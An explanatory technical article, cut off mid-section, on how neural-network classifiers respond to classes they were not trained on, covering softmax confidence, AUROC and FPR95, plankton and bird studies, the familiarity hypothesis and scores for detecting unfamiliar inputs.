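# How classifiers respond to classes they were not trained on, and how to test this with generated examples

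## What an unseen class is, and why a classifier must still answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by species or news stories by subject. Its developers fix the list of classes before training, collect labelled examples of each, and adjust the program until it classifies most of those examples correctly. Once in use, the program also receives inputs that belong to no class on the list. Unless it has a way to decline, it assigns those inputs to classes on the list too.

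In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten groups of small animals from the Baltic Sea, including snails, water fleas and several kinds of copepod (a tiny crustacean). It was right about 97% of the time on new images of those groups. They also tested it on ten other categories from the same image collection, which they had kept out of training. The classifier labelled most of the bivalves, the group that includes mussels and clams, as snails, and often labelled stray fibres as copepods.

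The classifier could not label the bivalves correctly, because "bivalve" was not on its list. The error is harmful because it is consistent. Ecologists use plankton counts to judge the state of a body of water, and they would mistake a sample full of bivalves for a bloom of snails. This pattern, in which a classifier assigns inputs from an unseen class to one or a few particular known classes, is called absorption.

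### From scores to probabilities

Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their final step has two parts. The network first computes a raw score for each class on its list. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

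The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms add up to 1. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, snail, copepod and water flea, and gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of snail is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. A second image has logits (−6, −9, −10), each exactly 10 lower than in the first. Its exponentials are about 0.00248, 0.00012 and 0.00005, and the first is again about 94% of their sum. Softmax gives the two images identical probabilities because it depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by $e^c$, which cancels in the division.

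So no softmax output means "none of these". The probabilities must add up to 1, so the largest of $K$ can never fall below $1/K$. The closest softmax can come is a uniform output, one third for each class in the example, and it produces the same output for logits of (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5). If a network gives an unfamiliar image low scores for every class, this is visible in the logits but not in the probabilities.

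Flat outputs are uncommon. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small changes in a logit into large changes in probability. For example, raising the snail's logit from 4 to 6 increases its probability from 94% to 99%.

A low probability does not stop a classifier from giving a label either. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) show a network with a list of 1,000 classes labelling a picture of rocks as a baseball at a probability of only 0.15, because that was the largest of the 1,000 probabilities. Rejecting labels below a minimum probability helps, but Bendale and Boult object that this rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Boult and colleagues make the same distinction in *Learning and the Unknown*,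 where they write that "uncertain is not unknown". For example, a classifier trained on snails but not bivalves may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a snail but not about a sharp photograph of a bivalve.

An eleventh class called "other" would reliably cover only the kinds of object in its training examples. Plankton researchers often use such a class. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up as the species of interest plus one background class, and notes that the background class needs representative examples even though its possible contents are endless. Training it on bubbles and fibres, for instance, gives no assurance about how the classifier will label other kinds of object that pass the camera.

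### New classes and changed appearances

A known class is one the classifier was trained to output. An unseen class has no examples in the training data and no label in the output list. "Unseen" is relative to the classifier, so a class that biologists have studied for two centuries can still be unseen.

Unseen classes can resemble the known ones closely (near) or hardly at all (far). Han and colleagues built a test with both kinds from 92 categories of images taken in Daya Bay, in southern China. They used 54 categories as the known classes. Another 26, including larval stages and small crustaceans called ostracods, were the near unseen classes, and the remaining 12, of bubbles, body fragments and drifting particles, were the far ones. They also added collections unrelated to the sea, such as handwritten digits, as a second, more distant far group. The division reflects human judgement,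 and a classifier's errors may not match it. Most people would see little resemblance between a fibre and a copepod, but the classifier of Chen and colleagues often labelled fibres as copepods.

An input can differ from the training data in its class or in its appearance. In an appearance shift, the class stays the same but the style, lighting, background or image statistics change, as when a copepod is photographed with a new camera. Papers usually call a change of class "semantic shift" and a change of appearance "covariate shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats them as separate axes, so an input can shift along either or both.

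Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that people normally want a classifier to keep giving the right label when only the appearance has changed, and to give no label when the class is new. But a hospital, for example, may prefer its system to refuse any scan that differs from the training data, whatever the reason.

A classifier rejects an input when it declines to give it a known label because some score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Two research fields study rejection. Open-set recognition aims to label inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unseen ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the wider task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data, whether in class or in appearance.

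In practice, open-set recognition and OOD detection overlap heavily. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection also concerns new classes, but the fields differ in three ways. OOD detection covers more kinds of task, such as assigning several labels to one image. Open-set researchers discourage using extra data in training. The two fields also build their tests differently, which a later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), identifies as the main difference.

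An open-set test typically splits one dataset by class. For example, a classifier is trained on six of the ten handwritten digits, then tested with the other four. An OOD test typically takes the unseen classes from a second dataset, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. The second dataset may also differ in camera, framing and resolution, and these differences may contribute more to a high detection score than the new class does. Han and colleagues criticize earlier plankton tests for this reason. Still, when Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests, the methods that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, so findings from both fields are useful.

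### AUROC and FPR95

Both fields rely on two summary figures. Suppose a classifier with ten known classes, and let the unfamiliarity score of an image be 1 minus the classifier's confidence. Ten images get these scores:

| Images from | Unfamiliarity scores |
|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Unseen classes | 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unseen-class input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known-class input. The five unseen and five known images form 25 pairs. The unseen image at 0.15 scores higher than three of the known images, those at 0.30 and 0.40 each score higher than four, and the last two each score higher than all five. The unseen image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives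 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose this measure over plain accuracy because a detector can be highly accurate without detecting any unseen classes. If 98% of inputs come from known classes, a detector that accepts every input is 98% accurate.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a system in use needs one. FPR95 is the share of unseen-class inputs still accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs. With only five known images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be 0.45. The unseen images at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 60%. Much of that is due to the one odd known image at 0.45. Without it, the threshold drops to 0.20, only one unseen image is accepted, and FPR95 falls to 20%, while AUROC rises from 84% to 95%. A trustworthy FPR95 therefore requires many known-class images, because the few strangest ones determine the threshold.

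Some papers use almost the same name for the reverse quantity. They set the threshold so that it rejects 95% of unseen-class inputs, then report the share of known-class inputs it also rejects. In the toy set that share is 40%, because rejecting the unseen image at 0.15 also rejects the known ones at 0.20 and 0.45. Chen and colleagues report the reverse quantity. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) has the definition given above, and Han and colleagues report both. They lean towards the first for plankton, where images of the species of interest are rare and the rest is mostly noise. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive.

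### Where the problem was first stated

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues published the first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* in July 2013. They credit earlier face-recognition trials, in which the submitted face might belong to nobody in the gallery and the system had to be able to return no match. Those trials had a testing protocol but, as far as Scheirer and colleagues knew, nobody had defined the problem itself.

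Their definition starts from a picture of the space of possible inputs. A simple classifier separates dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a flat boundary between the training examples. Everything on one side counts as "dog", out to infinity, including vast regions with no training example anywhere near. A raccoon that lands there becomes a dog. Scheirer and colleagues call the far-off region open space, and define the open space risk of a recognition function $f$ as the fraction of the territory labelled "dog" that lies in it:

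$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the function gives the label and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. Open-set recognition then means finding the $f$ that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the ordinary error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of that error. Labelling nothing as "dog" would make $R_O$ zero but $R_E$ large, so the two have to be traded off.

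They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The Baltic plankton problem has 10 training classes, 20 testing classes and 10 target classes (the ones the system should identify), which gives an openness of about 18%. Openness would be zero if the test had no unseen classes. Scheirer and colleagues insist that a proper test must have openness above zero, so testers have to leave some classes out of training and include them in the test.

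Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, took up this problem under the name "open-category classification". The phrase came from machine learning, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) lists a close variant among the field's names. The forum post *Open-Category Classification* calls for classifiers that can reliably output "I don't know" on inputs far outside their training data. It connects this to the larger hope that an AI agent could recognise when its instructions are ambiguous and ask for clarification.

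The post proposes a training penalty on the share of input space that the classifier assigns to any known class, so that the classifier treats inputs as unknown unless the training data support a known class. This penalty is closely related to open space risk. The post reports no experiments, and much of it discusses how one might estimate this volume. A commenter pointed out that if the penalty is multiplied by the classification error, a classifier can bring the product to zero by labeling every input unknown.

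### Tests made from generated examples

Holding classes back works well for comparing methods, but it is less useful for finding out how an existing classifier will behave. The tester needs labelled images of the held-back class and has to train a new classifier without it, so the classifier being tested is not the one in use. Borrowing images from another dataset avoids the retraining, but again makes it hard to tell whether the classifier is responding to a new class or a new camera. Neither method helps much with classes for which hardly any images exist. Plankton researchers are still discovering species, as Han and colleagues note, and a product classifier will have to classify products that nobody has designed yet.

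A generated test runs a classifier on examples of unseen classes made by a generative model, which is a model that produces new images, text or sound, often from a written description. Suppose a lake authority expects an invasive mussel that has not yet arrived. Before the first real larva appears, the authority could generate pictures of the mussel's larvae in the style of its own camera and run them through its current classifier. The result could mislead the authority in three ways: the pictures may show something other than the larvae, they may carry generator traces (features that come from the generation process rather than the class) that change the classifier's output, and the species that arrives may be one nobody thought to generate.

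## What classifiers do with unseen classes, and why they can be confident

On average, classifiers assign lower confidence to real examples of unseen classes than to examples of known classes, but they still assign very high confidence to a large minority of the unseen examples. The lake authority needs to know this before it can interpret its classifier's response to generated larvae.

### Confidence on unseen plankton

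Chen and colleagues ran their plankton test on three image collections. Besides the Baltic animals, they used phytoplankton (mostly microscopic algae) from the Baltic, with 41 known and 9 unseen classes, and plankton from a Swiss lake, with 19 known and 16 unseen. Each collection came from a different type of camera and had its own classifier.

All three classifiers used DINOv2, an encoder that its developers trained on unlabeled images, to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. Chen and colleagues left the encoder unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a linear head, the final layer that computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features.

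| Collection | Accuracy, known classes | Mean confidence, known | Mean confidence, unseen | Known images at 0.90 or above | Unseen images at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic animals | 96.6% | 0.96 | 0.71 | 89.2% | 28.0% |
| Baltic phytoplankton | 96.4% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 91.4% | 50.4% |
| Swiss lake plankton | 97.6% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 91.6% | 38.5% |

Confidence was lower on unseen classes in every collection, so it helps distinguish them from classes the classifier was trained on. Using 1 minus confidence as the unfamiliarity score gave AUROCs of 92%, 88% and 89%, higher than any other score in the comparison. But a confidence threshold of 0.90 would still have accepted more than a quarter of the unseen images in the Baltic animal collection and half of the unseen phytoplankton images.

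Classifiers were about as confident, or more confident, on images that contained no plankton as on images of unseen plankton. On the Baltic animal scanner, mean confidence was 0.86 for bubbles and fibres and 0.69 for unseen animals. Confidence reached 0.90 on 57% of the bubble and fibre images, compared with 24% of the unseen animal images. Plastic beads also got higher confidence than unseen phytoplankton. In the Swiss lake, the two groups were about equal. Here too, human judgements of how close an image was to the trained classes were a poor guide to the classifiers' behaviour.

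Absorption appeared in all three collections, not just with the Baltic bivalves and fibres, although the receiving classes differed. Suppose a classifier with ten known classes labels 100 images from unseen classes. Spreading them evenly would add ten to each class's count, which a biologist might never notice, while a single class that absorbed them all would gain 100. Average confidence and AUROC are the same in both cases, so a tester has to look at the assigned labels to find absorption.

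### What rejection does to the counts

Rejection is the obvious remedy, and it can make the counts worse. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the true make-up of a sample with the estimated one. Let $p_i$ be the true share of class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the estimated share, with one extra class for everything unseen or rejected. Their error measure amounts to

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

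which is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for an estimate with no overlap at all.

For example, a plankton sample might contain 300 snails, 100 copepods and 100 bivalves, where bivalves are the unseen class. A classifier that never rejects and labels every bivalve a snail estimates 80% snails, 20% copepods and nothing unseen. Its error is half the sum of the absolute differences from the true proportions, (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. A strict threshold that rejects every bivalve, but also half the snails and half the copepods, changes the estimate to 30% snails, 10% copepods and 60% unseen, and doubles the error to 0.4. The second system catches every bivalve but estimates the proportions less accurately than the classifier that never rejects.

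Something similar happened in the experiment. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on one group of images, then drew artificial samples of 500 images from another group and estimated their make-up. The table below shows four of the methods they tried for choosing the confidence threshold. One method maximised detection F1, which balances the share of images from unseen classes that are rejected against the share of rejections that are correct.

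| Aim of the threshold | Error, Baltic animals | Error, Baltic phytoplankton | Error, Swiss lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Maximise detection F1 | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Reject 95% of unseen images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Minimise the error itself | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

For the Baltic animals, the F1 threshold accepted only 43% of the known animals in the test images, whereas the threshold that minimised the error accepted 92%. Under the two strict rules, almost all of the error came from rejecting known animals, which an ecologist would read as a population collapse. Under the 95% acceptance rule, most of it came from assigning images of unseen classes to known classes, which an ecologist would read as a bloom.

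Tuning the threshold to the counts worked only slightly better than setting it to accept 95% of known images, and it depended on having the right mix of unseen inputs. When Chen and colleagues sampled images at their natural frequencies, unseen classes made up 10% of the tuning samples but 71% of the test samples, and the tuned threshold worked poorly on the test samples. It also did worse than simpler rules on samples in which bubbles and fibres made up a fifth or more of the images, because the tuning samples contained none. The same problem can easily arise in a generated test, because the tester chooses the mix.

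### Confident errors on near unseen classes

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) tested near unseen classes in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. They trained a linear head on DINOv2 features to classify 100 bird species from the CUB dataset, then tested it on 100 other species. With a confidence threshold that rejected 24% of the known birds, the classifier still accepted 16.3% of the unseen ones. It accepted 44.2% of the unseen birds that had a confidence of at least 0.9.

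The second figure is higher because it counts the same accepted birds as a share of a smaller group, the unseen birds with confidence above 0.9. This system rejects on confidence alone, and it rejected some birds in that group, so its threshold must have been higher than 0.9. Every unseen bird it accepted therefore belongs to the group. Dividing 16.3% by 44.2% shows that the group makes up about 37% of all the unseen birds, and a threshold of exactly 0.9 would have accepted all of them. That 37% falls within the range from the plankton collections (28% to 50%), which suggests that those figures were not peculiar to plankton.

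Chen, Xiao and Fang single out the high-confidence group because many systems send only doubtful cases to a person, so no one in those systems reviews a confident error. Raising the confidence threshold further does not remove the problem. The classifier accepted 71% of the unseen birds with confidence of at least 0.99.

Chen, Xiao and Fang also compared encoders on photographs of aircraft, with 50 known and 50 unseen variants. Replacing an older encoder, ResNet50, with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%. It also raised the share of high-confidence unseen aircraft that the system accepted from 48% to 87%. They conclude that stronger features can amplify the risk. However, these figures come from default thresholds, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. When they tightened the DINOv2 system until it rejected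 70% of known aircraft, it accepted 33% of the high-confidence unseen aircraft, though hardly anyone could use a classifier that rejects so many known aircraft.

### Better classifiers usually rank unseen inputs better

An earlier, well-known result seems to show the opposite. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small network with three methods on standard image collections, splitting each collection into known and unseen classes in five ways. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unseen ones was 0.95.

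Vaze and colleagues then tested existing classifiers trained on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For the unseen classes, they assembled an "easy" set of 1,000 categories unlike the known ones and a "hard" set of 1,000 similar ones. Across many network designs, the correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard set. Within a single family of networks, it was almost perfect on both. The team also improved an ordinary classifier by training it for longer and on more varied images, and it beat the best methods designed for open-set recognition on four of six benchmarks.

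Both findings can hold, because AUROC measures order and the aircraft figures measure acceptance above a fixed level. Here are two invented classifiers, each with three known and three unseen images:

| Classifier | Confidence on known images | Confidence on unseen images | AUROC | Unseen images at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 67% | 0 of 3 |
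| Stronger | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.60, 0.92, 0.95 | 100% | 2 of 3 |

The stronger classifier separates the groups perfectly, and a threshold of 0.96 would reject all three unseen images. With a threshold of 0.90, it makes two confident errors, while the weaker classifier makes none. So a team that upgrades its classifier but keeps its old threshold may accept more unseen inputs, even though the new classifier separates the groups better.

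We also can't infer much from the correlation about how good rejection is in absolute terms, because it compares classifiers on the same task, and on a hard task even the best may be poor. For an example outside images, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, trained a classifier on brain recordings of four common types of seizure and tested it on four rare ones. The best of seven unfamiliarity scores reached an average AUROC of 66%. When they removed each common type from training in turn and treated it as unseen, every score fell between 54% and 58%, barely better than guessing. The rare types came from only 17 patients, so the 66% is a rough figure. The test recordings of known types also came from new patients, which may have made those recordings look unfamiliar too and partly hidden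 the difference between known and unseen types.

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why more accurate classifiers tend to be better at rejecting unseen classes. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. With unlimited data, the usual training objective would produce a calibrated classifier, and a more accurate classifier is plausibly closer to that ideal. Its low confidence would then be a better sign that something is wrong. This last step is weak because calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier of snails and copepods could still give every bivalve a confidence of 0.99. The argument makes the correlation between accuracy and rejection unsurprising, but the support for that correlation is empirical.

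One network in the ImageNet comparison, a vision transformer, rejected unseen classes better than the trend with accuracy would predict. Its developers had first trained it on a larger collection that included categories from the "unseen" sets. Any classifier with a large pretrained encoder, including the plankton classifiers, could have the same problem, because the encoder may have been trained on many examples of a class that was left out when training the head.

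### Features shared with a known class

The most common cause of confident errors is probably that an unseen class shares the features a classifier uses to recognise a known class. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this the "familiarity trap". To measure it, they trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They trained the networks from scratch because a pretrained encoder might already have been exposed to the unseen species. The unseen species were at increasing distances from the known ones in the biological family tree, starting with species in the same genus.

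Species from the same genus were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 68% for birds and 75% for insects. Detection generally improved with evolutionary distance, up to animals that were neither birds nor insects, but dropped for plants and fungi, the most distant group. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants had often been in the background of the training photographs. If so, pictures of plants share many features with those photographs despite the evolutionary distance.

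They also tried to reduce this problem directly by adding a training penalty that discouraged features useful for identifying broad groups, such as a whole genus or family, and so favoured features specific to one species. For birds, AUROC on species from the same genus rose from 68.0% to 69.9%, with accuracy on known species about the same. The gain is small, and detection of more distant classes got worse, but the result supports the idea that shared features cause the confusion. A heavier penalty improved rejection further but lowered accuracy, and beyond a certain point both got worse. Rejection therefore depends on more than accuracy on known classes, even though the two are usually correlated.

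A small made-up example shows how shared features turn into confidence. Suppose a plankton network has one feature for a rounded shell and another for long antennae, each running from 0 to 1, and computes its logits like this:

- snail: 5 × shell − 2 × antennae
- copepod: 4 × antennae − 2 × shell
- water flea: always 0

A clear picture of a snail has shell = 1 and antennae = 0. Its logits are 5, −2 and 0, and softmax gives snail a probability of 99%. A bivalve's shell is also rounded, but not quite the shape the feature responds to most, so suppose shell = 0.8. Its logits are 4, −1.6 and 0. Although the top logit is a fifth lower, the probability of snail is still 98%.

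The bivalve has a hinge between its two shells, which no snail has, but the calculation does not include this difference. Training on snails, copepods and water fleas does not reward learning a feature for hinges. A large pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 may well have such a feature anyway, but the head's weights for it were learned from images without hinges, so a strong hinge signal does little to lower the snail logit.

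This is the idea behind the "familiarity hypothesis", which Lang and colleagues credit to Dietterich and Guyer. The hypothesis is that when a network's scores reveal an unseen class, they do so mainly because familiar features are missing, and that new features contribute little. In the example, the only sign of the bivalve is that its shell feature is 0.8 instead of 1.

In a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, an image of a known class raises about ten features above a given level on average, while an image from one of the other four classes raises only about six. Blurring the main object in an image of a known class also lowers its top logit, much as switching to an unseen class does. In one test, the AUROC for distinguishing known from unseen classes fell from 67% to 54% when the known objects were blurred.

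If the hypothesis is right, the classifier will make two kinds of mistake that don't depend on how strange the unseen class is. It may wrongly reject a snail half hidden behind debris because familiar features are missing. And if a picture shows a snail beside an unknown larva, the classifier will find all the features of a snail, accept the picture and miss the larva. Framing therefore matters in a generated test, since an image of a larva next to an ordinary copepod shows little about how the classifier handles the larva.

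The hypothesis also suggests why a wider training set helps. Adding 80 classes to the ten known ones during training, and ignoring the extra classes when scoring, raised AUROC from 76% to 89%. A classifier that has to tell more classes apart learns more specialised features, so an unseen class is less likely to activate the ones that matter.

### Confidence far from the training data

Shared features explain why a classifier can be confident about bivalves, but networks can also be confident about inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is unavoidable for ReLU networks, a very common type, if inputs can grow without limit.

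The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function $\max(0, t)$. A ReLU network consists of layers that compute weighted sums and then apply this function, which replaces negative results with zero. Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its weighted sum. As long as no unit switches between off and on, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the network has one such formula in each.

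Now take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. For an image this means making every pixel brighter in proportion. The point $\alpha x$ travels outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it, and since there are finitely many regions it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each class's logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$:

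$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, s_k + a_k$$

$s_k$ is the slope for class $k$ in that direction and $a_k$ is a constant. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, one class's logit eventually exceeds all the others by an amount that grows linearly with $\alpha$. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so that class's probability approaches 1.

For instance, with two classes and logits of $0.5\alpha + 1$ and $0.3\alpha + 4$, the first class has the lower logit until $\alpha = 15$, where the two are equal. Its logit is 3 higher at $\alpha = 30$, which gives it a probability of 95%, and 7 higher at $\alpha = 50$, which gives it a probability of 99.9%.

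More precisely, for almost every $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is some $\alpha$ and some class $k$ for which the network's confidence in $k$ at $\alpha x$ is at least $1 - \epsilon$. The theorem assumes that no region has two classes whose linear formulas differ only in their constants, which is almost certainly true of an ordinary trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, only means that $\alpha$ must be larger to reach the same confidence. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that simple ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along every direction from the origin.

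Classifiers' high confidence far from the training data comes from their architecture. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network gives every class nearly equal probability far from the training examples, because its logits approach zero there.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and $\alpha$ therefore cannot grow without limit. They still tried the construction on random noise. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid because their pixels were too bright, but when Hein and colleagues brought the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 0.95. Valid images of noise can therefore also get high confidence,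 though the theorem does not guarantee it.

They also tested a cure. They trained a second version of each network to give uniform probabilities on noise images and on the most misleading small changes to them. These are mean confidences for the CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Test images | Ordinary training | With training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
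| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The fix worked on noise and carried over well to house numbers, but it had no effect on photographs of other objects. This is good evidence that confidence on nonsense inputs and confidence on unseen classes similar to the training classes have different causes. Fixing the first gives a developer no reason to assume that the second has improved.

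### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report what looks like the opposite of Hein's theorem. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs moved towards a fixed value close to the best constant guess, meaning the single output that would do best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in training. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, the least confident output softmax can produce.

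Kang and colleagues checked this on eight datasets of images and text, with several network designs and training objectives. They measured how unusual a test set was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant guess. The trend held fairly consistently, but not for adversarial inputs, which are images altered to produce a wrong answer.

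Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's weights and biases. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and after training those weights respond strongly only to the few patterns that are common in the training data. An unusual input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks with every layer. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. They found that the biases alone produce something close to the best constant guess. This is an extreme case of the familiarity hypothesis, in which the network finds so few familiar features that the input hardly affects the output.

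The two results concern different changes to the input. Hein's theorem describes what happens when an input's pattern stays fixed and its size grows without limit. Kang and colleagues kept inputs at roughly normal size and changed the pattern by rotating digits, adding noise or replacing photographs with sketches. Their mathematical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size.

The same network can show both Kang's drift and the high confidence we would expect from Hein's theorem. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input exactly doubles every logit. Suppose such a network has two classes, and an ordinary photograph gives the right class a logit lead of 6, for a confidence of 99.8%. A noise image of the same overall brightness matches the network's weights poorly and gives a lead of only 0.5, for a confidence of 62%, which is Kang's drift. Multiplying the noise by 12 raises the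 lead to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%, as we would expect from Hein's theorem. Cameras and file formats keep pixels within a fixed range, so the drift is usually more relevant to image classifiers. The theorem matters more where inputs have no natural upper limit, as with some sensor readings or financial figures.

Even for images the drift is only a tendency. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues was more confident about noise (0.83) than about photographs of other objects (0.76), the opposite of what Kang's account predicts, although their digit classifier behaved as predicted. Kang and colleagues say that they cannot yet specify when one can rely on it. They also studied changes of appearance, in which the correct class was still one the network had been trained on. A sharp photograph of a bivalve is different because it is a normal image with strong, familiar features, and nothing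 in their mechanism would make its signal shrink.

Drifting towards a cautious output also doesn't make a classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues compared two systems on a task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One was a standard classifier. The other predicted the points for each option, including abstaining, and chose the highest. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the points for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, against 0 for abstaining. As inputs grew stranger, the second system's predictions drifted towards these values and it abstained more often. The standard classifier almost never abstained, however strange the input, because its constant guess was a list of class frequencies and one of them was always the largest.

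That last detail suggests that a class can absorb inputs because it was common in training, as well as because it resembles them. If 60% of the training images were snails, and nothing in training corrected for the imbalance, the constant guess would be "snail" at 0.6. Very unfamiliar images would then tend to be classified as snails whether or not they looked like one. A tester who finds that the snail class absorbs the generated larvae can look for the reason by running some far unseen classes through the same classifier. If those are classified as snails too, resemblance is probably not the reason.

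## Deciding which response to measure

A tester can ask whether a classifier is less confident on examples of an unseen class, whether the system rejects them, and whether the labels are sensible if the system has to give them. The answers can differ, for example if confidence falls from 0.99 on snails to 0.93 on bivalves but a threshold of 0.90 still accepts every bivalve. The label "snail" might suit someone counting animals with shells, but not someone watching for an invasive mussel.

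Confidence is worth measuring when no threshold exists yet, for example when a team is choosing between two classifiers, or when people review the least confident predictions first. Only the order of the inputs by confidence matters in these cases, so AUROC is suitable. For a system already in use, the tester should count how many unseen inputs pass its actual threshold, which may differ from the one used to compute FPR95. The labels matter most in systems that cannot reject inputs, such as a phone app that names every plant, but in other systems they still matter for inputs that pass the threshold. The lake authority acts on counts, so it needs to know both how many larvae its system accepts and which labels they get.

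### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest score is confidence itself, which papers call the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. It is the largest $p_i$. The energy score uses the same logits but skips the division that makes probabilities add up to 1:

$$\text{energy score} = T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

$T$ is a constant, often set to 1. With $T = 1$, the logarithm of the confidence equals the top logit minus the energy score. Confidence therefore depends on how far the top logit is above the others, while the energy score depends on how high the logits are overall. The images with logits (4, 1, 0) and (−6, −9, −10) both had a confidence of 94%, but their energy scores are 4.1 and −5.9.

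In the made-up plankton network from the previous section, a clear snail has logits (5, −2, 0) and a bivalve has (4, −1.6, 0). Confidence drops only from 99% to 98%, while the energy score drops from 5.0 to 4.0. The larger drop helps only if the energy scores of real snails vary by much less than 1, and a snail partly hidden behind debris could easily score 4.0 too.

Both scores use only the logits, so they don't reflect any feature that the final layer discards, such as the bivalve's hinge. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot for unseen classes that are similar to the training classes and produce confident logits.

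Distance-based scores use the features directly. For the Mahalanobis distance, one averages the features of each class's training images to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and estimates one table of variances and correlations, $\Sigma$, for all classes together. The distance from an image with features $h$ to class $c$ is

$$d_c = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

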